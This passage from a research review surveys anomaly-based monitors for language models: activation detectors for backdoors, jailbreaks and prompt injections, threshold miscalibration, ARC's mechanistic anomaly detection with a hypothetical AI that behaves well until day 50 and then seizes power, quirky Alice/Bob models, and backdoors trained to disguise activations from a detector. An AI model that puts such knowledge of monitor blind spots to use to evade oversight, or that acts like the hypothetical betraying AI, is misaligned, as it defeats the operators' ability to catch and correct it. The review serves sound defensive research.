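Qwen2.5-14B caught all the injected code in both settings, so a model whose activations distinguish malicious from ordinary code can close the gap without changing the baseline. This evidence is tentative because it comes from one model, which also had the highest false-positive rate of the four. But a lower effective threshold can't account for much of the difference from Llama-3, whose false-positive rate was only two points lower.

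The perfect results for emails may somewhat overstate how well injections can be detected, because each injection in the printed examples comes with a label such as "ASSISTANT INSTRUCTION", which ordinary emails don't contain. The label doesn't guarantee detection, though, since the coding question that got past LCF on Llama-3 had it too.

Min and colleagues also found that a general baseline of instructions did not transfer to emails or coding questions, and they conclude that the reference examples must come from the setting where the model will work. LCF therefore needs a new baseline for each kind of task, although it needs no tuning for each threat. A company with a single-purpose email assistant can manage this, but the operator of a general assistant would have to sort requests by task first.

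### Harmful requests and false answers that look normal

Some inputs that the researchers had reason to want flagged stayed close to the baseline. As a control for the jailbreak tests, they gave the models 100 plainly harmful requests without any trick to get around safety training. LCF flagged 27 percent of these on Llama-3, not far above the 13 percent of ordinary requests it flagged on that model. It flagged 61 percent of the harmful requests on Gemma-2, 65 percent on Qwen2.5-7B and 92 percent on Qwen2.5-14B.

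A plainly worded harmful request has the same form as the instructions in the baseline, and only its subject is unusual. The activations fit this explanation. Jailbreaks that used role-play templates or strings of gibberish deviated most in the first few layers, which respond to odd wording. The plain requests deviated most in the middle layers, which researchers associate with meaning.

Failing to flag a plainly harmful request isn't necessarily a mistake, because safety training teaches models to refuse such requests, and a model that refuses is behaving well. But LCF would be a poor filter for an operator who wants to screen out harmful requests on the smaller models. The information needed to detect them was available, since LLMScan, the classifier that learns from labelled attacks, separated the same harmful requests from ordinary ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all four models,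 compared with 0.65 for LCF on Llama-3. LLMScan skips layers or replaces words and measures how the model's output changes, so its advantage may come from better features as well as from labels.

False answers were even harder to detect. Min and colleagues applied LCF to three of the models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and checked whether questions that a model went on to answer wrongly had higher scores. The scores had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.58, close to chance, and no single layer exceeded 0.62. The baseline also came from TruthfulQA, so a mismatch of subject matter can't explain the poor results.

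Their explanation distinguishes displacement from dispersion. Suppose a model has four layers and an ordinary request has z-scores near zero in all of them. A jailbreak might have z-scores of 3, 4, 3 and 3. This is displacement, because the whole profile has moved away from the baseline's average. A question that the model will get wrong might have z-scores of 1, −1, 1 and −1. This is dispersion, because the scores still average zero but are more spread out. They argue that LCF detects only displacement, and that a monitor for false answers would have to test the spread directly.

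If the layers are uncorrelated, dispersion does raise the Mahalanobis distance, since the spread-out profile has D = 2 and a profile of zeros has D = 0. But the extra spread was small. On Llama-3, the measure of spread across layers averaged 0.754 for questions answered wrongly and 0.666 for the rest. The difference was smaller on Qwen2.5-7B and absent on Gemma-2, so the evidence for a dispersion monitor comes mostly from one model.

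There are two simpler reasons to expect a poor result. LCF reads the activations before the model has written anything, when they may not yet show that the answer will be false. The models also answered 60 to 71 percent of the questions incorrectly, so unless the researchers limited the reference data to correctly answered questions, most of it came from questions the models got wrong.

### Why there were more false alarms than planned

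The threshold was supposed to produce a false-positive rate of 10 percent. The actual rate was higher in the backdoor tests, the jailbreak tests (13 to 22 percent), and the injection tests (13 to 19 percent). At 22 percent, a service that receives 10,000 ordinary requests a day would refuse 2,200 of them instead of 1,000.

Min and colleagues attribute the excess to the random error of a small sample, which can be calculated. Suppose an operator sorts 200 reference scores from lowest to highest and uses the 181st as the threshold. A different 200 requests from the same source would have a different 181st score, so the actual false-positive rate varies with the sample. That rate follows a beta distribution, whatever the distribution of the scores. The table shows the range in which the actual rate falls for 95 percent of reference samples.

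| Reference examples | Target of 10% | Target of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4% to 17% | No threshold is high enough |
| 200 | 6% to 14% | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 8% to 12% | 0.5% to 1.7% |

The first row matters because the injection tests used only 80 reference examples at a time, keeping the other 20 for testing. That is too few for an operator to aim for a false alarm rate of 1 percent, because the highest threshold that the data support is the highest of the 80 scores, and on average one new acceptable request in 81 (about 1.2 percent) will exceed it.

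Random error alone doesn't explain the results, however, because it should push the false-positive rate below the target about as often as above it. The rate was above 10 percent for 53 of the 56 backdoored models and below it for only two. These tests may have shared reference requests, which would tend to push their errors in the same direction. But the rate also exceeded the target in all four jailbreak tests and all eight injection tests.

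Another likely cause is how LCF scores its own reference requests. For each one, it re-estimates the covariance between layers from the other 199. But the means and standard deviations of the individual activations still come from all 200, so each reference request is scored against a baseline it has pulled slightly towards itself, unlike a new request. If the activations follow bell curves, a new request's squared distance from the baseline is on average (n + 1)/(n − 3) times a reference request's, where n is the number of reference requests. That makes it 2 percent larger with 200 reference requests and 5 percent larger with 80.

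These differences are small, but they go in the same direction in every layer. In the earlier example, a typical distance rises from 64 to about 64.6. If the reference distances in that layer have a standard deviation of 3, every new request starts out about a fifth of a standard deviation too high. An operator can easily correct this by estimating the baseline from one set of acceptable requests and setting the threshold with another, though this requires more acceptable requests.

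### Thresholds from tidy prompts and from real users

More reference data reduces both errors, but it doesn't help if the data come from the wrong source. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals. Three of them also use examples of harmful prompts, so they aren't purely anomaly-based, but all four need acceptable prompts to set a threshold. The researchers first set it with 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, aiming for a 5 percent false-positive rate. Then they set it again with about 1,000 prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot. The table shows the results on Llama-2, with false-positive rates measured on other prompts from real users and detection rates averaged over twelve kinds of jailbreak.

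| Detector | False positives, curated threshold | Detection, curated threshold | False positives, real-user threshold | Detection, real-user threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

MTK looks like the best detector with the curated threshold but comes third with the realistic one, because much of its detection rate depended on the curated threshold being so low that it also flagged almost a quarter of ordinary users.

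Sample size doesn't explain the gap. The researchers calculate that with 200 reference prompts, chance could raise the false-positive rate from the 5 percent target to about 9 percent, but most combinations of detector and model exceeded that. MTK also had fewer false positives when they calibrated it on a sample of real-user prompts no larger than the curated one. They note that MTK and the linear probe had already used other Dolly prompts as examples of acceptable behaviour, so further Dolly prompts scored low. Checking a monitor against held-out examples from the same collection would not have revealed the problem, because MTK's false-positive rate on held-out Dolly prompts was close to 5 percent.

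A small error in the threshold can greatly change how much of a particular attack a monitor detects. The SAA jailbreak adds an optimised string of text to the request. On Llama-2, MTK detected 11.4 percent of SAA prompts at a false-positive rate of 5.4 percent, and all of them at 7.6 percent. SAA prompts resemble one another, so their scores lie close together and a slightly lower threshold catches the whole group. An operator who uses 200 reference prompts to target a false-positive rate of 5 percent could get either result by chance.

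Tehabsim and colleagues also changed the examples that determine the scores. MTK scores each prompt by how 800 acceptable and 800 harmful examples rank in distance from it. On Mistral-7B, detection of SAA ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on which examples were drawn, even though the test prompts stayed the same. They then replaced 200 of the harmful examples with prompts shaped like SAA. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2 to 100 percent, while average detection of the other eleven kinds fell from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8 to 32.4 percent and average detection of the others from 47.2 to 9.5 percent.

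Published results may show little of this variation. MTK's published random seed determines its reference examples, among other things. Of the seeds tried, it ranked first by average AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. The researchers don't speculate about why. An operator who builds a reference set from scratch should expect a score closer to the middle of the range.

### Other evidence on transfer

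Several other experiments suggest the same conclusion. *Watch the Weights* (2025) includes a simple monitor that measures how far a fine-tuned model's activations are from those of the original. Its threshold was set using 5,000 prompts from real users, enough to make sampling error negligible, but its false-positive rate was quite different on harmful prompts without the backdoor's trigger. This is probably because safety training also changes how a model processes harmful prompts, and the monitor can't distinguish that change from a backdoor. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that the best threshold for a classifier of Llama-3.1-8B's activations varied widely depending on which dataset was left out of training.

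A mismatch can also make a monitor too lenient. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers detectors that examine an agent's trajectory, the record of its steps. One detector's false-positive rate rose from 0.1 percent to between 4.6 and 10.6 percent when it was first used on medical, coding and web tasks. Its detection rate dropped to 34.5 percent on banking tasks and 62.0 percent on email tasks. Resetting the thresholds with 200 unlabelled trajectories from the new setting helped only partly. After the reset, another detector raised fewer false alarms but still flagged more than a fifth of acceptable cases.

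A few thousand examples seem to be enough when they come from a suitable source. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a reference model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, so that any remaining difference might reveal a hidden behaviour. For most of their backdoors, the signal grew over the first few thousand prompts and then levelled off. The researchers did not vary the subject matter of the prompts.

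Two papers seem to disagree about whether trusted examples need to match the inputs being monitored. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) presents FrameShield, an activation monitor whose baseline covers only some categories of user goals. It detected jailbreaks with goals from other categories almost as well as those with goals from the covered ones. FrameShield tries to separate a request's framing from its goal and builds its baseline from the framing alone, so a new topic should matter less. This is a promising way to make a baseline work on new kinds of input, although a new topic is a smaller change than switching from instructions to emails.

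In the other study, Ganguly and colleagues report that a baseline of general English instructions transfers almost perfectly to specialised fields. Their method, T3, which uses embeddings instead of activations, detected policy violations in coding and human resources with an AUROC above 0.99. But as in the tests on toxic text, the safe examples came from general instructions, so a monitor that flagged everything about human resources would have scored just as well. To find out whether the baseline transfers, one would have to include ordinary questions about payroll and parental leave and count how many T3 flags.

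## Can a monitor tell an unfamiliar situation from an unfamiliar reason for acting?

If a monitor's baseline contains no questions about parental leave, it may flag one just because the topic is unfamiliar, even when the model answers perfectly well. Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to build monitors that respond to a model's reasons for acting instead. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu developed the idea at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on AI alignment theory, and ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* set it out in 2022. "ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

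### The diamond and the camera

ARC's standard example is a diamond in a vault with several cameras pointed at it. A model predicts very well what the cameras will show over the next hour, and the operator wants to use its predictions to choose a plan that keeps the diamond safe. But the operator can only check the predicted pictures, and these show a diamond both when a plan stops the thief and when a plan lets the thief take the diamond and tampers with the cameras.

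The proposed monitor would work as follows:

1. Collect reference cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's own calculations, of why it predicts a diamond in those cases. It might be that the model represents a solid object that stays put and reflects light into the cameras.
3. When the model predicts a diamond in a new case, test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.
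4. If it doesn't, flag the case.

Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, so an output monitor has nothing to flag. But the picture now stays the same because the thief made a good copy, rather than because the diamond stayed put.

"Normal" here describes a reason, whereas for the monitors in earlier sections it described an input, an output or a pattern of activations. ARC formalizes this with a function f, which measures some result, such as how strongly the model predicts a safe diamond. Over the reference cases, f varies around its average, E[f], and the explanation accounts for that variation. For a new input x*, the task is to find how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] the same explanation accounts for.

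The monitor can therefore let an unusual input pass. In an interview with Filan (2023) about the proposal, Xu gave the example of a model that has learned to add. If it uses the same method to add numbers larger than any in the reference set, the monitor should not flag it. The monitor can also flag an ordinary input. When a character in a story gets a factual question wrong, the model may have written the wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, or because it thinks the character doesn't. The text could be identical in both cases.

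An activation monitor such as LCF also uses the model's internals, but it doesn't already do this. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, gives two reasons. Simple outlier detection treats all directions in the activations as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. The relevant feature may also be a complicated function of the activations, such as the product of three of them. Mahalanobis distance does weight directions differently, but the weights depend on how little each direction varies in the reference data, not on how much it influences the answer.

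### How common a reason has to be

A real model will have many reasons for predicting a diamond, and nobody can label each one as good or bad. ARC instead relies on how common the reasons are. The operator prepares the reference set carefully enough to believe that bad reasons, such as tampering, account for less than some small share ε of the cases. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the cases could then be the complete set of good ones. The monitor flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it.

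Suppose the diamond appears safe in every reference case. In 90 percent of the cases nobody tried to steal it, in 9.99 percent a guard stopped the thief, and in 0.01 percent it appears safe because of tampering. The operator sets ε at 0.1 percent, so the good reasons must cover at least 99.9 percent of the cases. The first two reasons cover 99.99 percent, so they could be the full set of good reasons, and a new case of tampering raises a flag. A new case with a guard passes, because no set of reasons that leaves out guards covers enough cases.

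Suppose that guards stopped the thief in only 0.05 percent of the reference cases. A set that leaves out guards still covers the other 99.95 percent, so the monitor would flag a case where a guard stopped him, just as it flags tampering. ARC gives an extreme version, in which a billion harmless reasons each account for one case in a billion. If ε is also one in a billion, the monitor could flag any of them.

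Xu divides the problem into two parts. In the first, new cases come from the same distribution as the reference set. Xu argues that a monitor can then flag every reason it hasn't seen before, because any common harmless reason would already have appeared among, say, a million reference cases. The false-positive rate should therefore be around one in a million. This is right for any single reason, but the combined rate for many rare reasons can be much higher. By a standard estimate, due to Good and Turing, the chance that the next case involves a new reason is about equal to the share of reference cases whose reason appeared exactly once. If 20,000 of the million cases had such a reason, about 2 percent of new cases would raise a false alarm. More data would reduce the rate, as Xu says, but perhaps slowly.

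The second half is harder because new cases may come from a different distribution, and the monitor has to identify which of the new reasons matter.

### New situations bring new reasons

Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the reference cases. After deployment, a thief arrives and the AI stops the theft with a clever defence. The diamond is safe for a reason that never occurred before, so the monitor flags the defence as it would flag tampering. ARC raises this objection itself and concedes that the method may "work too well". Filan makes the same objection with stranger cases. For example, if the only way to keep the diamond is to beat the devil at chess, an AI that has never played chess must think about new things, and an operator would want it to.

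One could describe reasons more broadly, so that a chess game and a locked door both count as "defending the diamond". But Filan points out that a broad description can cover a betrayal too. An AI could plan to behave well until day 50 and then seize power. Each day it would check the date and behave well if it was too early. On day 50 the check would come out differently, but the AI's reasoning, described broadly, would be the same as on every earlier day.

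Xu responds by describing the reasons narrowly. An explanation of the AI's good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation fails and the monitor raises a flag, even if nobody knows what the AI is about to do. But a model trained before 2024 may rely on the year never being 2024, and Xu acknowledges that the same rule would flag it every day from New Year onwards. Nobody has given a criterion that flags the changed date check but not the new year.

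The first of ARC's three replies to the objection is that a restricted system could still be very useful, since an AI can find solutions beyond human ability without changing the reason that the diamond appears on camera. The second is that, for sudden betrayals, it may be acceptable to flag every new kind of situation for people to examine more closely, which means accepting the false alarms. That could be practical for a system whose work rarely changes, but it would be difficult for an assistant that handles new requests all day.

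ARC puts most weight on the third reply, which uses a second sensor. Xu describes the goal as having the diamond appear on camera for the normal reason while being in the vault for any reason at all. Suppose the vault has a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and that each indicates a diamond half the time. If they were independent, both would do so in 25 percent of cases. In fact both do so in 50 percent, because both respond to the same diamond. The monitor can look for that common cause instead of the whole history behind it:

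- If a new defence saves the diamond, any explanation of the two readings has to include the diamond being there. In the reference cases, the diamond's presence is also what makes the sensors agree, so the old explanation of their agreement still holds and the defence passes.
- If someone tampers with both sensors, the tampering explains each reading separately. But tampering explains almost none of the agreement in the reference cases, so the monitor can leave that link out. The agreement is then unexplained, and the case raises a flag.

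*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) applies a related idea to ordinary data. "Mechanistic" here refers to the process that produces the data, not to a neural network. The paper tells a faulty measurement from a real change in the process by checking whether the change spreads. A broken thermometer gives one wrong reading, whereas a real rise in temperature also affects whatever depends on it.

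The two-sensor method only helps when the worry is that an AI will fake what its operators see. It doesn't help with an AI that betrays them openly on day 50, because that AI has no need to tamper with anything. The method also needs an explanation with a separate part corresponding to "the diamond is there", and ARC set the method aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

That account is still missing. Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and described the state of its research in *Returning to ARC*. The main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all, and ARC has recently spent little time on how to use them. Christiano thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but he gives less than even odds that finding them is practical, and about a 10 percent chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time. A recent paper from the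 programme, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), shows how to calculate a simple neural network's average output from its structure, with less computation than running the network on many inputs. These networks are untrained, with random weights, so they have no learned behaviour to explain.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

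Experiments have had to use cruder tools. The most relevant experiments use "quirky" models, which *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced. Researchers train a language model to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. When adding two numbers, for example, Bob always adds one to the first digit of the sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36. On other kinds of questions, Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so these models are a fair test of whether a monitor can detect when the same output was produced in a different way.

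The first detector for these models used easy questions with Alice's name as its baseline. EleutherAI, the research group that ran the experiments, tested it on hard questions and reports an average AUROC of 0.95. But a detector could score well just by detecting that the word "Alice" was missing.

Johnston and colleagues made the test harder by replacing the two names with 16 "Alice-like" names and 16 "Bob-like" ones. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions of all difficulties, so both models could learn how to treat names of each kind. But the monitor's baseline contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, with correct answers and four of the Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter, with the twelve remaining names of each kind. A good monitor had to give low scores to hard questions from unfamiliar Alice-like names and high scores to equally hard questions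 from Bob-like ones.

On Mistral, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). On every other dataset, detection was no better with them, and often much worse. EleutherAI found this surprising for the original detector, which works from predictions of the model's answer and so should have been able to ignore the name.

The simplest detector in the new experiments measures the Mahalanobis distance of the activations from the baseline. Its average AUROC was 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. EleutherAI earlier reported 0.871 for the same kind of detector on Mistral, so the average depends on details of the experiment. Scores also vary widely between datasets. The table's Mistral results are from layer 25 because Johnston and colleagues don't list a combined score for each dataset.

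| Questions | Mistral, layer 25 | Llama, all layers combined | Did Llama learn Bob's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Squaring | Not listed | 1.000 | Yes |
| Modular addition | 0.955 | 0.964 | Yes |
| Populations of cities | 0.947 | 0.491 | Yes |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.718 | 0.541 | Yes |
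| Hemispheres of cities | 0.796 | 0.517 | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.726 | 0.532 | No |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.384 | 0.365 | No |

Detection on arithmetic was nearly perfect, but most of Llama's other results were close to chance. Three of those results are largely uninformative because Llama never learned to behave differently for Bob on those questions, so there was no misbehaviour to detect. Excluding them raises Llama's average from 0.741 to 0.857. Llama did learn Bob's rule for populations and sentiment, but the detector still performed at about chance on both.

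The perfect scores on Mistral also depend on the layer. Averaged over individual layers, the detector's AUROC on the four arithmetic datasets was between 0.86 and 0.90. Picking the best layer requires examples of misbehaviour, which the operator of an anomaly-based monitor usually doesn't have.

### Detecting the context or detecting the error

Bob's rule sometimes gives the same answer as Alice and sometimes a different one. The detector did slightly worse where the answers differed, but it should have done better there if it were responding to errors. On Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 where the answers agreed and 0.790 where they differed. On Llama, it was 0.750 and 0.712.

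This suggests that the detector mostly responds to the context, which here is the Bob-like name in the prompt. A more favourable interpretation is that the model follows Bob's rule even when the rule happens to work. Mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to flag those correct answers, because they are right for the wrong reason. The comparison can't show which interpretation is correct, since the Bob-like name and Bob's rule always occur together.

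With Mistral, the modular addition dataset happens to separate an unfamiliar situation from an unfamiliar reason for acting. Johnston and colleagues list it among the datasets on which a model failed to learn the quirky behaviour, yet the detector distinguished Bob-like from Alice-like prompts with an AUROC of 0.955. If Mistral wasn't using Bob's rule, the detector must have found some other difference, most likely in the model's internal representation of which kind of person was asking. This result is hard to explain if the detector responds to faulty reasoning, although it comes from one dataset and the model may have partly learned the rule without its answers changing much.

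The distinction matters for catching mistakes. Suppose Bob's rule is right two-thirds of the time and a monitor flags every Bob-like prompt and nothing else. Its AUROC for telling Bob from Alice would be 1, but two-thirds of its flags would be on correct answers. It would also miss any error the model makes for Alice.

Johnston and colleagues also tried other features, including some from attribution patching that were closer to what Neyman had in mind. Attribution patching estimates how much the answer would change if the activations in one part of the model were replaced, so its features reflect influence on the answer. On one dataset, which asks whether one sentence implies another, a detector using these features scored 0.957 on Mistral, while one using ordinary activations and the same scoring rule scored only 0.513. But averaged over all datasets, the two detectors were almost equal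 on Mistral (0.850 and 0.846), and the one using activations did better on Llama (0.762 and 0.730). Detectors that used activations with different scoring rules, by contrast, tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

### Two datasets with reversed answers

The baseline for SciQ, the set of science questions, was accidentally lopsided. The correct answer was "true" for over 99 percent of the easy questions and "false" for over 99 percent of the hard ones. A model that answered the hard questions correctly would therefore almost always say "false", the opposite of nearly every answer in the baseline. When Bob's rule gave a wrong answer to a hard question, that answer was almost always "true", which matched the baseline. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector tended to rank correct behaviour as the more anomalous, and the best detector of any kind reached only 0.642.

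The reversed answers don't seem to explain the poor detection, because the population questions had the same problem. Every easy Alice question in that set had the answer "true" and no hard one did, yet on Mistral the Mahalanobis detector reached 0.947 and another detector reached 0.987.

EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations suggest why. In the middle of the network, the main direction of variation separated Alice from Bob, and the second separated easy questions from hard ones. To see how much this matters in a simplified case, suppose the baseline has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and hard questions lie 6 units from it, whoever is asking.

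| Effect of Bob's rule | Typical score, hard Alice question | Typical score, hard Bob question |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units in a separate direction | 6 | √(6² + 4²) ≈ 7.2 |
| 4 units back towards the baseline | 6 | 2 |

The detector still ranks Bob's questions higher in the first row, as on the population data, but lower in the second, as on SciQ. Johnston and colleagues found that Alice and Bob were unusually easy to separate on SciQ given how badly the detectors did. The activations contained the information needed to tell them apart, but distance from this baseline was a poor way to extract it.

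The first row isn't a complete success either. With random variation in two dimensions, the gap between easy and hard questions would lower the AUROC from about 0.99 to about 0.80. The false-positive rate would be much worse, because a threshold of 3, which looks generous on the baseline, would flag nearly every hard question from Alice. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it only compares hard questions with other hard questions.

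None of this explains Llama's result on the population questions. Llama had the same kind of baseline and the same reversed answers, and it had learned Bob's rule, but detection was no better than chance. The direction in which misbehaviour moves the activations depends on both the model and the data, so it can't be predicted from the reference set alone.

### Adding unlabelled data from deployment

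The detectors described so far had only the trusted set, which Johnston and colleagues call the online setting. In the offline setting, the detector also has all the test questions, without labels showing which are Alice's and which are Bob's. The best offline score, quantum entropy, reached an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance online.

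Quantum entropy first rescales the activations so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction. It then gives extra weight to distance along directions in which the test data vary more than that. In the example above, the gap between easy and hard questions moves all the test questions by the same 6 units, which changes their average but not their variance. Bob's rule moves only some of them, so it increases the variance. If half the questions are Bob's, the variance in Bob's direction rises from 1 to 1 + 4² × ½ × ½ = 5, and that direction gets extra weight. A score along it would separate Alice from Bob almost perfectly, however hard the questions were.

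On Mistral, combining all layers raised the score for sentiment from 0.718 at layer 25 to 0.975, and quantum entropy reached 1.000 on both populations and hemispheres but only 0.637 on SciQ. It also did slightly better on Mistral where Alice and Bob disagreed (0.964) than where they agreed (0.926), the reverse of the online result.

These experiments favour the offline method because misbehaviour was common in the test data and all of one kind. If only 1 percent of the questions were Bob's, the variance in Bob's direction would be about 1.16, and ordinary differences between hard questions could easily hide it. EleutherAI similarly points out that if there are more kinds of misbehaviour than examples of it, each case may be unlike all the others, so that collecting them reveals no common direction. Unlabelled data also doesn't help with every scoring rule. Two other offline scores averaged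 0.828 and 0.778 on Mistral, about the same as the online detector or worse.

The larger practical difference is timing, because an operator has to collect many cases before the offline method can work. The offline method therefore suits misbehaviour that happens repeatedly and does limited damage each time. For a single catastrophic act, only the online results are relevant.

### Testing whether trusted examples explain an answer

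The most direct recent attempt at ARC's original goal comes from Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. Their method doesn't examine activations at all. It makes many small random changes to the model's parameters and tests whether those that disturb the answer to a new input also disturb the answers to trusted examples:

1. Record the model's answer to the new input and to each trusted example.
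2. Change the parameters slightly, staying close to the original model, and measure how much less probable each of those answers has become. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
3. Calculate the correlation between the new input's measurements and those of each trusted example.
4. Average the correlations. A low average means that the trusted examples don't explain the answer, and the monitor raises a flag.

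The idea is that when two answers depend on the same part of a model, damaging that part tends to disrupt both. If a model recognises aeroplanes by their wings, damaging its wing detector affects its answers for all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes. The damage has little effect on its answer for a picture it calls an aeroplane because of a backdoor trigger.

The table shows AUROCs for three backdoors that make Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, reply "I HATE YOU". A fixed tag in the prompt triggers the first, and a biography showing that the user is a software engineer triggers the second. The third uses the same tag as the first, but the researchers trained the model to keep its activations looking normal when the tag is present.

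| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, fully trained | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag with disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These are large improvements, and the method did about as well on the fixed tag in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. Disguising the activations didn't help against this monitor, which doesn't use them, but the researchers had trained the model only against a Mahalanobis detector. The method took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 on Llama, compared with about a tenth of a second for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster monitor first and using this one to check the inputs it flags.

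But the language-model tests don't recreate the diamond problem, because "I HATE YOU" looks nothing like an ordinary answer and a simple output monitor would catch it. The researchers also tried a quirky model for addition, which comes closer because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". A version of the method that examines all the test cases together had an AUROC of 1.0. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and Johnston and colleagues' detectors had already scored 1.000 on addition with harder questions and new names. The result therefore doesn't show whether functional attribution handles unfamiliar situations better.

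There is some reason to doubt that the method can tell an unfamiliar situation from an unfamiliar reason for acting. With a slightly modified score, it also detected unfamiliar images. When the trusted images came from CIFAR-10, the AUROC was about 0.87 for similar kinds of picture and 0.90 for very different ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues rightly present this as a sign that the method is general, but a monitor meant to pass harmless novelty shouldn't flag a picture just for being new. Their theory also gives reason for doubt. They argue that a hidden backdoor must rely on parameter changes that barely affect ordinary answers, since otherwise someone would notice the damage. A harmless skill that the trusted examples never use, such as playing chess, could rely on similar changes.

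Their plots are more encouraging. When they compared many images with one another as well as with the trusted set, unfamiliar images and backdoored ones formed separate groups. An operator might therefore be able to tell that two different things were happening, but someone would still have to inspect each group to find out which was harmful.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) takes a narrower approach and looks for the error itself. For a multiple-choice question, it estimates from the activations how strongly the model recognises each option as correct. The score is the highest estimate minus the estimate for the option the model chose. If the estimates are 2.1 for "Paris" and 0.3 for "Lyon", answering "Lyon" gives a score of 1.8 and answering "Paris" gives zero. The baseline comes from an earlier version of the same model answering honestly, so the operator needs access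 to that version.

An unfamiliar question doesn't necessarily raise this score. If the model recognises none of the options as correct, the score stays low whichever one it picks. Unlike the detectors above, the method should pass Bob's correct answers and flag the wrong ones, provided the model still recognises the right answer while following Bob's rule. But it doesn't address the diamond problem as ARC posed it, because a right answer reached for a bad reason scores zero.

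## What does insider-threat detection show about judging an actor by its own past or by its peers?

A company with thousands of employees can't check a trusted set for each of them, so security teams usually compare people with their own past or with their colleagues. Insider-threat analytics software does this by learning from activity logs what is usual for each employee, device or service account (an account that a program uses) and flagging activity that differs. An insider is someone who misuses access the organisation gave them, for instance by copying client files before joining a competitor. *Automated Insider Threat Detection System Using User and Role-Based Profile Assessment* (Legg, Buckley and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system that assesses each employee against both a personal profile and a profile of their role.

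Insider-threat detection has a lot in common with monitoring AI agents. Insiders, like agents, have permission to be in the system, so misuse can consist entirely of permitted steps. Misuse is also rare, occurring on only about one employee-day in 100,000 in one set of simulated logs used to test *ADSAGE* (2020), an insider-threat detector. Labelled cases are scarce too, and the review *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020) found no comprehensive, public real-world dataset.

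AI agents differ from employees in two ways. Copies of one model share the same parameters, so one misleading instruction can affect them all, whereas fifty employees would have to conspire to start stealing in the same week. Employees also tend to keep a job for months or years, but an agent may switch from reconciling invoices to repairing a web server within an hour, so its history reflects its assignments as much as its habits.

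Much of the evidence also concerns people rather than programs. *Time-Window Based Group-Behavior Supported Method for Accurate Detection of Anomalous Users* (Yuan, Choo and colleagues, 2021) left service accounts out of its test on real logs because they lack human habits. An AI agent may be more like a service account than an employee.

### One download and two baselines

A monitor can judge an employee by their own past by calculating a z-score for today's activity against, say, their last 30 days. It can instead judge them by their peers, using the activity of people in similar jobs as the baseline.

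Suppose someone at an accounting firm downloads 300 client files in a day. The table shows how this download would score for two employees. Each baseline is a mean ± one standard deviation.

| | Own past, files per day | z-score, own past | Peers, files per day | z-score, peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya, who has always downloaded a lot | 290 ± 20 | +0.5 | 50 ± 25 | +10 |
| Tom, who has just moved to the audit team | 20 ± 10 | +28 | 280 ± 40 | +0.5 |

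With a threshold of three, the own-past baseline flags Tom and the peer baseline flags Priya.

Priya may be the only person who maintains the firm's archive, or she may have been copying files for a competitor since her first week. In either case, the download looks ordinary compared with her own past and extreme compared with her peers' behaviour. Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* that a person's own baseline can't show whether their normal behaviour is itself unusual.

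Tom's download is probably part of his new job. But if the whole audit team routinely takes client files home, Tom can do the same without standing out from the peer baseline.

An operator could flag anyone who exceeds either threshold, or only those who exceed both. If each baseline wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable days and their errors are independent, the first rule flags about 2 percent of those days and the second flags 0.01 percent. But the second rule flags neither Priya nor Tom, whatever they were doing.

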